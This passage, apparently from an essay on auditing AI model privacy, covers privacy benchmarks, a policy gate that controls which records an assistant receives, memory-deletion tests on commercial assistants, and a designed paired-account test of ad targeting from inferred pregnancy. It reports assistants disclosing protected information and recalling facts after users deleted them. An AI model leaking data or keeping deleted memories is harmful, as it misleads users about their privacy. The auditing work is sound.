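Benchmark authors can reply that any test needs an answer key, and that requiring unanimous labels limits the test to clear cases. For example, a model that discloses a suspended nursing licence to a landlord violates almost any plausible norm. But this requirement also excludes disputed cases, such as using an inferred pregnancy to choose an ad, where a company most needs guidance.

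Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the theory are useful for checking compliance or measuring preferences, as long as researchers don't claim more than that. A company can stay within that limit by arguing for the legitimacy of its rules when it writes the specification, and using the test only to measure whether the assistant follows them. It should report that its assistant "followed our rules in 97 per cent of cases" rather than that it "protects privacy".

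They also warn that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. They write that earlier studies did not allow for rewording, but Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compared three wordings of each form and found that leaks varied less across wordings when the assistant had a supervisor.

### Enforcing the rules outside the model

If a model's judgment varies this much, a company may prefer to have a fixed program decide. *Privacy Conductor* describes a gate, a program between an assistant and an organization's records. An accountable person or body writes the policy in advance. The gate compares the requester's role and assigned cases with the label on each record, and releases the record only if the policy allows it. The gate never reads the request, so clever wording can't change the outcome. The assistant can't disclose the records the gate withholds,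 because it never receives them.

The researchers tested the gate on 2,520 possible flows, pairing each of 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, with each of 24 people. The gate followed the policy every time, as a fixed program should. They then had six language models, one in two configurations, write the labels. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86 per cent of the documents, but in the worst case matched the policy's list of permitted recipients for only 23 per cent. With these labels, the gate released 9 to 64 records that the policy withheld and refused 26 to 100 requests that the policy allowed, depending on the model.

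When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. One person wrote the original labels, so some of the model labels counted as errors may be reasonable, but that can't explain why a model's decisions changed between runs.

In a separate test without the gate, models judged 214 flows from court cases about HIPAA. The most accurate model was right 88 per cent of the time, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Because prohibited disclosures were rare, as some inferred attributes are, a model could have high overall accuracy and still make many of the errors that mattered most.

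In the pregnancy example, a gate could withhold old health chats while the assistant writes to a booking service. The gate wouldn't help if the user asked about folic acid and flats in the same conversation, because the model would already have both questions. The labels in *Privacy Conductor* include a field for attributes that a document implies, but the gate doesn't use that field to make decisions. A company would therefore also need a program that checks outgoing messages, like the one that applies the formal rules in the previous section.

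### Testing a live assistant

Outsiders can test some promises about memory using ordinary accounts. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 attributes and had them chat with five commercial assistants. They gave the attributes unusual values so that a correct answer was likely to come from memory rather than a guess.

ChatGPT's memory page showed 40 per cent of the attributes, but specific questions drew out 71 per cent. After the researchers deleted all memories and chats, specific questions still drew out 27 per cent from ChatGPT, under 1 per cent from Claude and none from Gemini, though other kinds of question recovered a few from Gemini. The test used only two invented people, but it is easy to repeat, and a company that promises deletion should be able to pass it.

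### A paired-account test of the ad system

Jarin and colleagues did not test ads. Earlier investigators found that OpenAI can link visits to advertisers' websites with ChatGPT accounts, but they did not establish whether it uses those visits to choose ads. An experiment with paired accounts can show what influences the ads without access to the company's systems. Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta developed the approach in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). They ran groups of simulated browsers that differed in one respect, such as the gender chosen in Google's ad settings, and compared the ads shown to each group.

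A test for pregnancy could work as follows:

1. Create 200 pairs of American accounts on the Free plan, with the same stated age, the same settings and the same everyday chats.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. One account asks about nausea and folic acid, and the other asks equally long questions about hay fever.
3. A week later, have both accounts open a new chat at the same time and ask the same question about larger flats.
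4. Have people who don't know which account saw which ad mark those for prams, cots and maternity clothes, using a list fixed in advance.

The test checks for ads beside the later question because OpenAI doesn't show ads near health questions. Each account supplies only one session because sessions from the same account would not be independent.

Suppose that a related ad appears in 36 of the 200 sessions after the pregnancy questions and in 12 of the 200 after the hay fever questions. The rates are 18 and 6 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. If the chats had no effect, the best estimate of the common rate would be 48 in 400, or 0.12, and the standard error of the difference would be

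√(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0325.

The difference is therefore about 3.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one this large, in either direction, about once in 4,500 such tests.

A coin toss decided which accounts asked about pregnancy and which asked about hay fever, so the difference between 36 pregnancy-related ads and 12 is strong evidence that the pregnancy questions changed the ads. None of the accounts had asked to buy anything for a baby, so the ad system would have broken the rule against using inferred pregnancies. The hay fever accounts saw 12 of these ads without asking about pregnancy, so the questions account for only about 24 of the 36, and the result doesn't identify which ones.

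The result also doesn't show how the system used the earlier questions to choose ads. The system may have stored the label "pregnant", or it may have matched the questions to ads by comparing lists of numbers that represent them. The test can't establish whether an advertiser learned anything, either.

Finding no difference would be weaker evidence. If the true rates were 6 and 9 per cent, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,200 sessions in each group. The company might also recognize the accounts as artificial and treat them differently.

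Other groups of accounts could test other promises. One group could tell the assistant that the vitamins are for a sister. If those accounts saw as many pram ads as the first group, the explanation would have had no effect on ad targeting. Other groups could turn personalization off or delete the health chat before asking about flats.

Only internal logs could show which programs read the folic acid question, whether any of them stored a conclusion, and what the company sent to advertisers. The company's engineers can also rerun a single ad decision without the question while keeping the same bids, which outsiders can't do. But the company controls its logs and could leave things out, so an independent auditor should ask for the logs of the test accounts, because the testers know exactly what they wrote from those accounts and which ads they saw.

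### Evidence to demand from a company

A regulator, journalist or business customer could ask for:

- the specification and the inventory of flows, both dated, so that a tester can tell what counts as a breach;
- leak and completion rates for the current model in the finished product, with several attempts at each task;
- the source of the answer key, how often human raters disagreed, and how many disputed cases the company left out;
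- results for inferences that are false, and for messages that only hint at an attribute;
- repeat results after each change to the model, its instructions or its memory system;
- a list of the decisions that a fixed program makes, who wrote its labels, and how often it wrongly releases or refuses information;
- deletion tests that question the assistant about the deleted facts;
- paired-account tests by outsiders, with permission to create the accounts and freedom to publish the counts whatever the result;
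- logs of everything the ad selector read in sessions that an independent auditor chooses;
- a record of the breaches the company has found, how many users each affected, and what it changed afterwards.
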